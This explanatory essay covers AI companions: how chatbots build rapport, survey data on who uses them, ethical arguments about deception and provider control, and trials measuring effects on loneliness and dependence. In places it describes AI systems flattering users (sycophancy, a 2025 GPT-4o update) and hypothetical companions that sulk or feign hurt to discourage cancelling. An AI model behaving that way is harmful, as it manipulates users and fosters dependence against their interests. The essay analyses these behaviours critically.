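# Safeguards for AI systems that form close relationships with people, and the harms to society they may cause

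## How AI systems build rapport and who forms relationships with them

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that gives a person companionship, whether or not its designers intended that. The definition depends on what the user gets from the system, not on how a company sells it. It therefore includes apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to, and also general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people mostly use for work and questions, when someone turns to one to talk through a divorce. The companionship only has to seem supportive and caring to the user, and the definition leaves open whether the system actually cares.

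Millions of people now have close relationships with AI systems. Many report comfort and useful advice. Others have become dependent, and some families blame a chatbot for a relative's suicide. People deciding whether these systems should exist, or what safeguards they need, first need to know how the relationships form and who forms them.

### Rapport

The bond tends to begin with rapport, the feeling people describe as having "clicked" with somebody. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport into mutual attention, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination (the sense of being in step). The paper treats rapport as a quality of an interaction, not an individual, though some people are good at producing it.

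A nurse might come home from a night shift and tell a chatbot that the ward was short-staffed again and she never got her break. If the chatbot replies "Again? Who was on with you?" instead of listing five tips for managing fatigue, it shows attention, because it takes up what she said and asks for more. Adding "You got a whole ward through the night, and I'm glad you're home" shows positivity. Coordination takes longer to develop. Three weeks later, she might type only "guess what" and the chatbot might reply "No break", an exchange that nobody outside the conversation would follow.

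According to Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, attention matters to rapport at every stage of a relationship. Positivity matters more than coordination early on, because strangers expect a little awkwardness and forgive it. Later, coordination matters more, and old friends can argue without losing rapport as long as they remain coordinated.

A person can build rapport by showing interest and warmth they don't feel, as Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal noted. They thought coordination was much harder to fake, because it depends on taking the other person's perspective and people have less conscious control over it. This is probably much less difficult for language models. A model can match a user's vocabulary and sentence length from the first message, and if it can draw on stored conversations, it can also produce remarks like "No break."

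Applying the scheme to chatbots requires some caution, because Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal were writing about posture, gaze and the timing of turns between people, and a text chat has almost none of that. Psychologists have also observed all three components in encounters with little rapport. The scheme is useful for describing what a chatbot does in conversation, but it can't be used to establish that a given user feels a bond.

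### From ELIZA to relational agents

Software could do some of this long before language models. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, matched patterns in what a user typed and turned the user's words back as questions, as a psychotherapist might. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people like a computer better when it flatters them or matches their personality, usually without noticing that they are treating it socially. But these were short laboratory sessions, and in 2005 Bickmore and Picard pointed out in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* that nobody had checked whether the effects last. They built a "relational agent", their name for a program designed to form a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user.

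Laura was an animated exercise adviser that users answered by choosing from menus. In a trial with 101 people, one group got a month-long exercise programme with no character, another got a Laura that kept to the task, and a third got a Laura that made small talk, showed empathy and referred to earlier conversations. After a month, the third group liked Laura more than the second did (5.2 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). When given the choice, 69% of the third group sent Laura a sentimental farewell, compared with 35% of the second. Three people in the third group pleaded with the experimenters to leave the program running.

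Participants with the friendly Laura did not exercise more than the others. Activity rose in all three groups during the month and fell in the fortnight after it, most sharply among those who had had the friendly Laura. In a small subgroup of sedentary participants, those with either version of Laura were more active in the final week than those with no character, so her friendliness doesn't seem to have made the difference. Bickmore and Picard suspected that the trial was too small and too short to find an effect on exercise, and they may be right, though it did find that participants became attached to Laura.

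The disappointment matters because designers mostly want rapport as a means to something else. Bickmore and Picard collected the reasons. Pupils who feel close to their teacher engage more in class, and in at least one experiment friends worked longer at a task than non-friends and remembered more of it. Patients who get on with their therapist tend to do better, and a doctor's empathy makes patients more likely to follow a prescription. Customers who deal with the same person each time trust that person more and recommend them to others. Most of this evidence comes from relationships between people, and much of it is correlational. But users also gave more intimate information to a computer when its text revealed more and more about "itself", and they became more likely to buy a product from it. A provider, meaning the company that runs the system, has a further motive to build rapport if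 its income grows with the time people spend talking.

### What produces rapport now

Laura used scripted dialogue, and users complained within the month that it was repetitive. Current systems can generate new text indefinitely, and they have more ways to build rapport. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) traces the human qualities that people attribute to chatbots to linguistic cues, displays of memory and emotional responsiveness.

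Memory seems likely to help AI systems build coordination with users. Bickmore and Picard report that references to a shared past are among the most reliable signs people use to tell conversations between acquaintances from those between strangers. The companion app Nomi advertises its long-term memory, which Michael Robb, of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, warns creates an illusion of a deepening relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with access to some participants' earlier chats but not others'. Over four weeks, this access made no difference to how engaging or likeable participants found the model. The result doesn't rule out that memory matters over a year, or to someone who already has a bond with an AI system.

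A persona gives the user a particular character to form a relationship with. Replika lets users choose a companion's appearance and personality, while Meta has put AI characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, where people already talk to their friends. Voice adds tone, which can change how users see a character even without words. Bickmore and Picard describe an experiment in which a computer character hummed back its users' intonation. The more often it matched their intonation, the friendlier and more sympathetic they rated it.

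AI systems also build rapport through what their text conveys about feelings and about themselves. Kirk and colleagues class this as relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes personality, humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience ("I've had weeks like that too"), self-disclosure that deepens over time, and signs of personal investment in the user. General-purpose models do a fair amount of this, and newer ones do more. Kirk and colleagues ran 100 test prompts through 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The average score rose by almost one point a year.

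Constant availability is harder to explain with theories of rapport, because no person is always available. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which drew on a survey of 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and on 30 interviews, found that people valued emotional resonance and personal replies, but also answers at any hour and endless tolerance, which no friend could supply. So chatbots appeal to people partly because they resemble a person and partly because they lack a person's limits. Making a chatbot sound more robotic would not affect the appeal of lacking those limits.

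### Two ways in

Some people install Replika or Character.AI because they want someone to talk to or a character to play with. Others form a relationship with an AI gradually, without intending to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this is the typical case.

A request for practical help can lead a user to confide in a chatbot. A worker who asks for help with a tense email ends up venting about the colleague. Someone who wants an apology text drafted reveals how guilty they feel after a fight with a partner, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor admits to being frightened. The chatbot then validates the feeling or suggests a way to cope, and the user discloses more. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendship at work, where people collaborate first and confide later. The chatbot is available when the user is upset, while friends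 may be asleep or may be the cause. Confiding in it also carries little risk of embarrassment or of burdening anyone, and a good first experience makes another such conversation more likely.

There is decent evidence that drift happens, but little on how often. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one, but people who post there are not representative of users in general. *She's Like a Person but Better* found that uses cross over in both directions, with people using ChatGPT as a confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. Shi and colleagues also cite the amount of emotional support that general-purpose systems provide, about 3% of all interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. This shows where people get support but not how they came to it, since a lonely person can open ChatGPT deliberately to look for it.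 Even so, a warning at sign-up to a companion app will never reach somebody who signed up to a general-purpose system for help with spreadsheets.

### How many people

Estimates of how many people form relationships with AI depend heavily on what surveys ask. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts the figure for companionship at 4%. Both uses are much more common among younger adults. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those 65 and over.

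Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". This figure is probably higher than Pew's because the definition is broader, not because the surveys conflict or use has grown rapidly. It includes anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves, which two-thirds of the group had done. Within the group, 38% had asked for advice on matters such as relationships or life choices, and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. These are roughly 10% and 5% of adult internet users, very close to Pew's figures.

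The Elon survey is more useful for understanding what the bond is like. Of the companion users it surveyed, 31% consider their chatbot a friend (equivalent to about 8% of all internet-using adults), and another 15% say it's more complicated than that. Nearly a fifth have given their chatbot a name. If they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 24% say they would miss it a lot and 36% say they would not miss it at all.

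In the UK, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults before their trial began and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the census, but everyone in it had volunteered for a study that involved talking to an AI, so the 33% may be somewhat high. Most of these users (68%) had gone to general-purpose assistants, while 5% had used a system built for companionship. Elon's figures are similar, with 83% of companion users on ChatGPT and 8% on Character.AI, but Elon recruited people by asking whether they used models like ChatGPT, which biases the result toward those models.

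The most quoted figure on teenagers' use of AI companions is also the least informative, because it relies on a broad definition. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one at least once. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and counted ChatGPT and Claude. About one in three teenagers had used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that runs from romance to practising conversation. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked a plainer question for Pew Research Center and found that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Pew also reported that 16% had used one for casual conversation. The pool of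 potential users is large. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day.

Romantic use is the hardest to estimate. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports that 19% of US adults have chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. In the Elon survey, 9% of companion users, or between 2% and 3% of adult internet users, had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months. The first figure should be higher because it covers any past use, but a gap this wide suggests that the two surveys reached different people or measured different things. The safer working figures for US adults are about one in ten using AI for support and one in twenty for company, with rates well above both among the young.

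### Three parties, and what counts as harm

Unlike a friendship between two people, a relationship with an AI companion involves a third party, the provider, which decides how the system behaves, holds the records, and can change or withdraw the system. Users are at least partly aware of this third party. In the Elon survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, yet only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that the conversations were private.

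Knox and colleagues consider an AI companion to have harmed someone, whether the user or anyone else, if that person is worse off overall than they would be in either of two alternative worlds, one where the companion doesn't exist and one where its provider designed it more responsibly.

Suppose a widower spends his evenings with an AI companion that sulks whenever he mentions his daughter, and he starts to see less of her. He may still be less lonely than he would be with no companion, but he is worse off than he would be with the same companion if it didn't sulk. On this definition, that is enough to count as harm, so being better than nothing is not a defence. The comparison with having no companion covers a different case, in which a companion is made as well as possible but still leaves its users worse off than they would have been without it.

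The second comparison could easily count too many designs as harmful, since one can always imagine a better one. Knox and colleagues limit it by considering only substantial harm, using realistic alternatives, and not counting a mere failure to benefit as harm. The last limit is hard to apply because being worse off than under a better design can be the same thing as missing out on that design's benefits. The judgment will therefore depend largely on what a provider could realistically have built.

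The two comparisons also need different evidence. The first needs a group of people who go without the companion, and the second needs a group who use a different version of it. Bickmore and Picard's three-group trial came close to having both groups, which surveys lack. In Elon's survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, but nobody asked how they would have felt without it or with a more carefully designed companion.

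## Deciding whether an AI system should offer a relationship at all

A provider has to decide what its system should be to its users before it can choose how the system should talk. It has roughly four options. Suppose a woman types at two in the morning that she can't sleep, and that her sister hasn't phoned since their mother's funeral.

A reserved tool would give her advice on sleep and perhaps the number of a bereavement line, without discussing the sister. A warm assistant with limits would acknowledge how hard the past few weeks must have been, ask about the sister and offer to help write to her, without claiming any feelings of its own. A companion for adults would have a name and a character, bring up what she said last week, and tell her how happy it was that she had come back. A supervised therapeutic system would take her through exercises chosen by a clinician, who would follow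 her progress and could step in.

The kinds of relationship an AI system can offer overlap in practice. Shevlin, in *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, sorts them into professional, therapeutic, caring, friendly and romantic relationships, but points out that someone may use ChatGPT for coding one day and for casual chat the next. Even a provider that has never considered whether to offer a relationship will end up with users who confide in its system. Providers should therefore start by writing a policy that states which relationship they offer, to whom and why.

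### Four values and an invented product

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, propose four values that a relationship with an AI assistant should respect: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They took these values from ethical writing about relationships between people and intend them as a minimum. Five of the six authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which build such assistants.

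A hypothetical service called Morning Call shows how the test works. A company wants to sell it for £15 a month to people over 65 who live alone. An AI character named Peggy would ring customers at nine each day, ask how they slept, remember their grandchildren's names and tell them she looks forward to their chats.

Morning Call's daily calls could benefit people by cheering them up. Manzini and colleagues don't expect every relationship to produce benefits, but they see a presumption against one that never does, or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. The risk they link to benefit is direct harm from disturbing output or bad advice, which becomes more dangerous when it comes from something that feels like a friend. A man who would double-check a website's advice about a missed heart tablet may follow Peggy's without checking. The company would need to test both how accurate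 the advice is and how readily subscribers follow it.

Flourishing concerns longer-term personal growth, including learning to live well with others. Peggy may hinder this growth through sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. If Peggy agrees every morning that a subscriber's son is selfish, the subscriber feels better but the quarrel continues. People who get used to company without conflict may also start to expect the same from other people, or stop seeking them out.

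Respect for autonomy requires valid consent, which means that the person is capable of consenting, does so voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. A subscriber with dementia may lack that capacity. If a daughter signs up her father, he hasn't consented. And a subscriber who has become emotionally dependent on Peggy can't easily refuse when the company raises the price to £40. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never create emotional dependence on purpose, for instance with messages suggesting that the AI missed the user. This would rule out Peggy's line about looking forward to the chats. Manzini and colleagues also recommend that developers test for dependence even when they didn't intend it, and doubt that accepting terms and conditions once, at the start, is enough for valid consent.

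Care is a commitment to meeting someone's needs. Software can only simulate that commitment, so here the responsibility falls on the company. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who doesn't register for an assistance programme because an AI assistant already helps them get around the city. Similarly, a neighbour who used to knock each morning might stop because Peggy was already phoning. If the company then closed the service, the subscriber would have neither the visits nor the calls.

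As planned, Morning Call fails the test, but the company could fix most of the faults. The test is less useful when the values conflict. For example, a subscriber may want Peggy to take her side against her son. Autonomy seems to favour agreeing with her, while flourishing seems to favour a gentle challenge. Manzini and colleagues warn against assistants that paternalistically override a user's own view of their interests, but they don't say how much weight that view should get. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues add that AI agents should complement human relationships and not substitute for them, but this is hard to apply to someone who has no such relationships.

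### The deception argument

Some philosophers think that no amount of fixing would make a product like Morning Call acceptable. The classic argument is about toys. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, discussed AIBO, a plastic robot dog whose publicity promised "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and the idea of giving such pets to lonely old people. His argument goes roughly like this:

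1. Robots feel nothing. They only imitate the behaviour of animals that do.
2. The main benefits of a pet's company, such as feeling loved, are available from a robot only if the owner believes, at some level, that it has feelings.
3. So these benefits depend on a delusion.
4. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. The duty is weak, but it applies when a delusion leads them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
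5. Designers who intend or foresee the delusion therefore act wrongly.

Sparrow thinks the deluded owner is more foolish than unethical, and he doesn't object to robots as entertainment, like television. But he argues that happiness based on illusion counts for little. He imagines connecting bedridden grandparents to a machine that convinces them they are going to dances and skiing, and he thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents came to prefer it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) describes a later version of the argument, in which Sparrow and Sparrow claim that care robots can succeed only by deceiving people, because people want someone to care about them and a robot can't.

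The first premise is probably still true of chatbots. Shevlin reports a consensus among consciousness researchers that current systems are unlikely to be conscious, though he calls the consensus unstable.

The philosopher John Danaher denies that the absence of feeling matters so much. His 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies starts from Aristotle's highest form of friendship, which requires shared values, honesty, equality and interaction in many settings. Critics object that a robot has no inner life and so cannot share anyone's values. Danaher replies that we have no access to our human friends' inner lives either. He argues that we judge friends by how they behave, so a robot that behaved equally well would be an equally good friend. He didn't think robots behaved that well yet. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argued that we can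 reasonably consider robots friends in Aristotle's sense.

Sounding concerned doesn't seem to be enough to show that a language model feels concern. It is good evidence in a person, because people who sound concerned usually are. But a language model has learned to produce the same sentences from an enormous amount of human writing, and it would produce them whether or not it felt anything, so a more convincing performance isn't better evidence of feeling.

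Danaher's second and stronger reply is that Aristotle also recognised friendships based on usefulness or pleasure, which can be one-sided and still worth having. For example, a tennis partner who lies about his job can still be a good tennis partner. Soldiers in Iraq gave a military funeral to Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot that had saved their lives many times, and nothing suggests they needed Boomer to share their values.

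People probably don't have to be deluded to enjoy a companion. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* likens feelings for robot pets to feelings for fictional characters, which readers have without believing the characters exist. Shevlin distinguishes between people who attribute a mind to an AI "ironically", as play, and those who do it sincerely. Many are in between, such as the Replika user who knew his companion was an AI but added, "He is real to me." Shevlin also cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who knew it better attributed more. He cautions that this may reflect uncertainty rather than settled belief. Hornsby argues that users who believe they are friends with a robot raise different ethical concerns from users who are knowingly playing a game.

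Sparrow's argument therefore applies to some users but not others, and a provider can't easily tell which. The provider can at least avoid encouraging the sincere belief by not having its system claim feelings. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on deception that leads to harm, such as by making people trust a robot with care it can't provide. Preventing such harm is a better basis for a provider's policy than a weak duty to see the world accurately, because a provider can look for harm.

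A further question is whether the relationship has any value of its own. Shevlin sees several obstacles to love, since many theories require mutual concern, felt emotion and free choice, and a companion app has no real discretion to turn anyone down. Friendship is more promising, since most people have several friends of varying closeness. Ryland, in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, treats friendship as a matter of degree and thinks people can have some degree of it with robots now. Sætra, as *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* reports, thinks love for a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control instead of mutuality and respect. If he is right, that is a reason not to sell a companion as a lover or a true friend, but people could still be allowed a lesser kind of company that they enjoy.

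### Loneliness and the right to choose

The argument for offering companionship has three premises: AI companions relieve loneliness for at least some adults (an empirical claim), many of those adults have nothing better available, and competent adults may choose their own company, even company that others consider second-rate. If all three are true, refusing to offer companions leaves lonely people worse off and treats them like children, which is the paternalism objection to strict safeguards.

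Some evidence supports the second premise. Shevlin cites a study in which lonely Replika users generally said they had sought it out because they were already lonely, not that it had made them lonely. Ethicists tend to put more weight on the dangers. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) examined 22 studies and found that most concentrated on risks, although some authors argue that human-like AI can support autonomy and well-being.

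The main reply is that providers exploit lonely people's need for company. Someone who has nobody else to talk to will find it hard to refuse a price rise or a request for personal information. Sparrow adds that old people are isolated largely because of how society treats them, and that selling them robots turns a shared responsibility into a private purchase. He would rather create more opportunities for human contact. But a provider deciding whether to launch Morning Call can't change how society treats old people, and a subscriber who doesn't get Peggy may well get no other company.

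Danaher goes further and suggests that robots could improve human relationships. He predicts that people will tend to ignore elderly relatives who need care, because they find caring for them unpleasant. He thinks a robot that took over some of the care might let a parent and child meet more as equals. This is plausible for a robot that helps someone wash, but less so for a chatbot, because it takes over conversation and leaves the physical care to the family.

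A provider can charge for meeting a need without exploiting it. An all-night pharmacy can charge for painkillers, but it would be exploiting its customers if it charged more to those in the most pain. Similarly, Morning Call can charge lonely people for a phone call, but it shouldn't have Peggy sound hurt when they try to cancel. In Knox and colleagues' terms, the fact that a companion is better than none doesn't excuse its being worse than one the provider could realistically have built.

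Paternalism is a strong objection to banning AI companions for competent adults, but a weak one to banning companies from manipulating those adults, because a choice obtained by manipulation isn't fully the user's own. The objection is also weak when the user is a child or has advanced dementia.

Reminders and limits for adults are harder to judge. Manzini and colleagues distinguish the preferences people reveal through their clicks from those they would have if they were well informed and had time to think. A provider can guess at the second kind or ask users about them. Morning Call could ask new subscribers whether they would like a nudge when they haven't mentioned seeing anyone for a fortnight. If someone says no, the company should generally respect that.

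### The power to rewrite a companion

Suppose Morning Call is completely honest about what Peggy is, and its subscribers are happy. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, would still object, because the company could change Peggy overnight. The company determines how Peggy responds, can change this without Peggy being able to resist, and can end Peggy. Lange calls this combination constitutive control. A provider has unilateral relationship revision power when it uses this control from outside the conversation, where the user can't hold it to account. Luka used this power when it removed erotic roleplay from Replika in 2023, and OpenAI used it when it released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering in 2025.

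Lange's argument has five steps:

1. The norms of personal relationships, such as keeping commitments, being safe to confide in and making up after a betrayal, presuppose three conditions. Independence means that each party's contributions come from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications. Non-control means that no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves. Non-substitutability means that no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues.
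2. AI companions fail all three, because of the provider's control.
3. Providers nevertheless design companions to make users expect what those norms promise.
4. It is wrong to create an environment that gives people warranted expectations it can't fulfil.
5. So designing such companions is wrong, unless something outweighs the wrong.

Lange identifies three consequences. He calls the first normative hollowing. If Peggy promises to be there for a widow every morning, nobody in the conversation has committed to anything. The second is displaced vulnerability. If the widow tells Peggy about her drinking, a company she has never spoken to controls what happens next. The third is structural irreconcilability. If an update makes Peggy curt, the widow can't reconcile with whoever is responsible. The company can apologise to its customers, but Peggy didn't make the change and can't answer for it.

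Lange's argument does not depend on whether Peggy has feelings. According to Lange, Sven Nyholm accepts that relationships with robots can be genuine but asymmetric, and thinks that AI lacks vulnerability, irreplaceability and projects of its own. Lange instead asks who controls the AI, and he thinks the problem would be worse if companions did have minds.

Lange also thinks disclosure doesn't solve the problem. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian woos Roxane with words Cyrano gives him. Lange argues that even if Roxane had known this, she couldn't have held Christian answerable for words that weren't his, or reached Cyrano by addressing Christian.

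The argument seems weakest at its fourth step. If a subscriber knows that the company can change Peggy, and Peggy never suggests otherwise, it's unclear why an expectation of permanence would be warranted. Lange answers that memory, warmth and personal attention produce the expectation regardless of what the user knows. They may well do so, but a predictable expectation isn't necessarily a warranted one. The argument is more convincing against a companion that promises to stay forever than against one that is merely friendly.

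Three other arrangements help to show what the conditions are doing.

| Case | Independence | Non-control | Non-substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI companion | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Companion on the user's own computer | Doubtful, since somebody else trained the model | Holds if only the user can change it | Holds if only the user can replace it |
| Friend on a company's payroll | Holds, unless the company scripts everything | Holds, with the same exception | Holds, since a replacement begins a new relationship |
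| Therapist bound by a clinic's rules | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds |

Lange exempts a companion that runs on the user's own computer and whose behavior the user controls, because no outsider can revise it. But if this companion tells its owner that it will always care, there is still nobody in the conversation to keep the promise. Normative hollowing can apparently happen even when no outsider can revise the companion, so Nyholm's question about what the AI lacks matters more than Lange allows. The owner can also rewrite the companion whenever it displeases them, which is close to what worries Sætra.

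Suppose Morning Call employs a human Peggy. Lange discusses a barista whose manager sets her hours and uniform but not her manner, and a nanny whose employers have to hire someone else if they dislike her temperament. The human Peggy is in much the same position. She can ignore the script, refuse an instruction or apologise. If five employees instead took turns being "Peggy", reading from a script and a shared file of notes, all three conditions would start to fail. The arrangement would seem objectionable for the reasons Lange gives, although it involves no AI.

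This supports his argument, but it also suggests that control comes in degrees. Lange's own example of a financial advice firm suggests the same. He thinks the firm does something objectionable if it cultivates deep personal reliance on an adviser whom it can reassign at any time, even though the adviser is a person who can answer back. His argument seems to depend largely on the wrong of encouraging reliance, and may not require total control.

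A clinic can limit a therapist to twelve sessions, prescribe a method and keep the notes, so it has some power over what the patient disclosed. The therapist still answers to the patient and can refuse the clinic's instructions. Patients can reasonably accept this outside control if the clinic has a complaints procedure and the therapist has a professional code, because the clinic can then be held to account. Lange's design principles are meant to make AI providers similarly accountable. An AI therapist working without supervision lacks this protection, since its provider could change its personality halfway through treatment. Supervision helps because it gives the patient a clinician who can answer for what happens.

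### What "pro tanto wrong" forbids

Lange concludes that designing these companions is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning there is a weighty reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. For example, breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is pro tanto wrong. It's still the right thing to do if a neighbour needs driving to hospital, although you still owe your friend an explanation.

Under this argument, a provider may still offer an AI companion if the companion does enough good, though Lange thinks this is harder to claim for a provider that profits from expectations it can't meet. That good outweighs the duty but doesn't remove it, so the provider still owes users protections such as notice of changes. A weaker version applies to general-purpose assistants. If a provider can foresee that people will use its assistant as a companion, it must either design the assistant to disengage from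 such use or accept the obligations that come with allowing it.

### Early precautions and a written policy

*Monitor impact of affective AI in care on human-human relationships* reproduces recommendations that the IEEE, an international engineering association, published in 2019, well before the current generation of chatbots. The IEEE said that intimate systems must not contribute to stereotypes or to gender or racial inequality. They must not psychologically manipulate users unless the users know and have opted in. Designers should avoid contributing to users' isolation, and they must publicly acknowledge side effects, such as attachment to the system or interference with relationships between human partners. Sellers should not market a system as a person. The IEEE allowed some opacity in uses such as emotional therapy, as long as responsible parties could inspect the system.

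Most of this still looks sensible, and AIBO's publicity would have gone against the recommendation to be open about what the product is. The exception for manipulation is risky. Someone might reasonably agree to let a system nag them about smoking, but a box ticked at sign-up is poor evidence that they would welcome being made to feel guilty when they try to stop using it. The recommendations also don't say how to measure isolation, so a provider could claim to comply without measuring it.

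A written policy has to be more specific. Morning Call could write that it offers a warm assistant with limits to adults living alone who sign up for themselves, because many of them want a daily conversation and can't get one. Under this policy, relatives could pay but could not enrol anyone. Peggy would keep its name and memory, but would claim no feelings and make no promises about the future.

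The policy should also explain why the company rejected the alternatives. A reserved tool wouldn't meet the need, and a therapeutic system would require clinicians, whom the company doesn't employ. A full companion would add simulated affection, which the company could defend only with evidence that it benefits adults in ways that ordinary warmth doesn't. The policy should also name a result that would make the company withdraw the service, such as finding that subscribers spend less time with other people than similar people who never signed up do.

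Setting a policy is harder for the provider of a general-purpose assistant, because people use it for many different reasons. A warm assistant with limits is probably the best default here too. A reserved tool would respond coldly just when someone began to confide in it. A companion would also be a poor default, because it would push a relationship on people who only wanted help with a tense email.

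## Estimating the effects on the individual user

Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot for fifteen minutes may be no less lonely a month later, so findings about whether AI companions help their users can depend on when researchers measure the effect. They can also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot may help someone more than fifteen minutes of doing nothing, but less than fifteen minutes with a friend.

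A randomised trial gives the best evidence of cause and effect. The researchers assign people to chatbots at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a clear difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot. A survey of people who already use companions is weaker evidence, because those people chose to use them. Lonely people are more likely to want a companion, so users could be lonelier than non-users even if every user benefited. Following the same people for months helps show whether the loneliness or the chatting came first, but losing a job or getting divorced could still have caused both.

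### Relief within minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, recruited 601 people online and assigned each to spend fifteen minutes doing one of five things: chatting to an AI companion, chatting to an AI that posed as a person, chatting to another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing, without a device, a pet or anyone to talk to. Before and after this, everyone answered questions about how lonely they felt.

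Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points with the AI companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 with another participant. Both drops were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). YouTube produced a smaller drop that could have been due to chance, and the people who did nothing became lonelier. Participants also felt less lonely after using the AI companion than they had predicted.

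The relief is probably real, but some of the comparisons are weak. Doing nothing made people lonelier, so an activity didn't have to be very good to beat it. De Freitas and colleagues also excluded half of their recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, although including them didn't change the pattern. The main analysis had 54 people with the AI companion and 46 with another person, too few to establish that the two are equally good. And the other person was a stranger doing paid online tasks, whom the participant was unlikely to meet again.

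De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment, in which an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness. From another experiment, they concluded that the relief depended more on whether people felt heard than on how competently the chatbot managed the conversation.

### Four weeks at five levels of warmth

Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to find out what happens after the novelty wears off. Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. Participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

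The researchers set the model's warmth with a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding, and then added a multiple of it to the activations partway through the model:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

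Setting λ to zero leaves the model unchanged. Positive values make it warmer and negative values make it more formal. Each participant talked to a model with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. If a participant mentioned a bad night, a model at −1 might reply with a list of sleep tips, while a model at 1 might sympathize and describe its own bad nights.

If Kirk and colleagues had put the same instructions in a prompt, participants might have talked the model out of them. In tests where a simulated user asked the model to change its style halfway through ("act more like a tool"), prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered Llama moved by less than a quarter of a point.

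The trial also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy. Half of all participants were randomly given a model with memory of their earlier chats, but this made little difference to most outcomes. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

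Most of the results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, so they estimate the effect of how an AI system behaves rather than the effect of having one. The warm settings were also more sycophantic, so some of their effect may come from flattery.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may barely enjoy the tenth cigarette of the day and still crave the next.

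Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported each week by rating their agreement with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, because participants had slowly tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

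Wanting, by contrast, increased. Over the month, separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all five settings, and somewhat faster as λ increased. Participants with warm models also felt better understood, by 10 points, but this feeling weakened over the month, and it weakened faster with the warmer models. Early excitement also fades in a good friendship, but the friends come to understand each other better, whereas these participants felt less understood as their separation distress grew.

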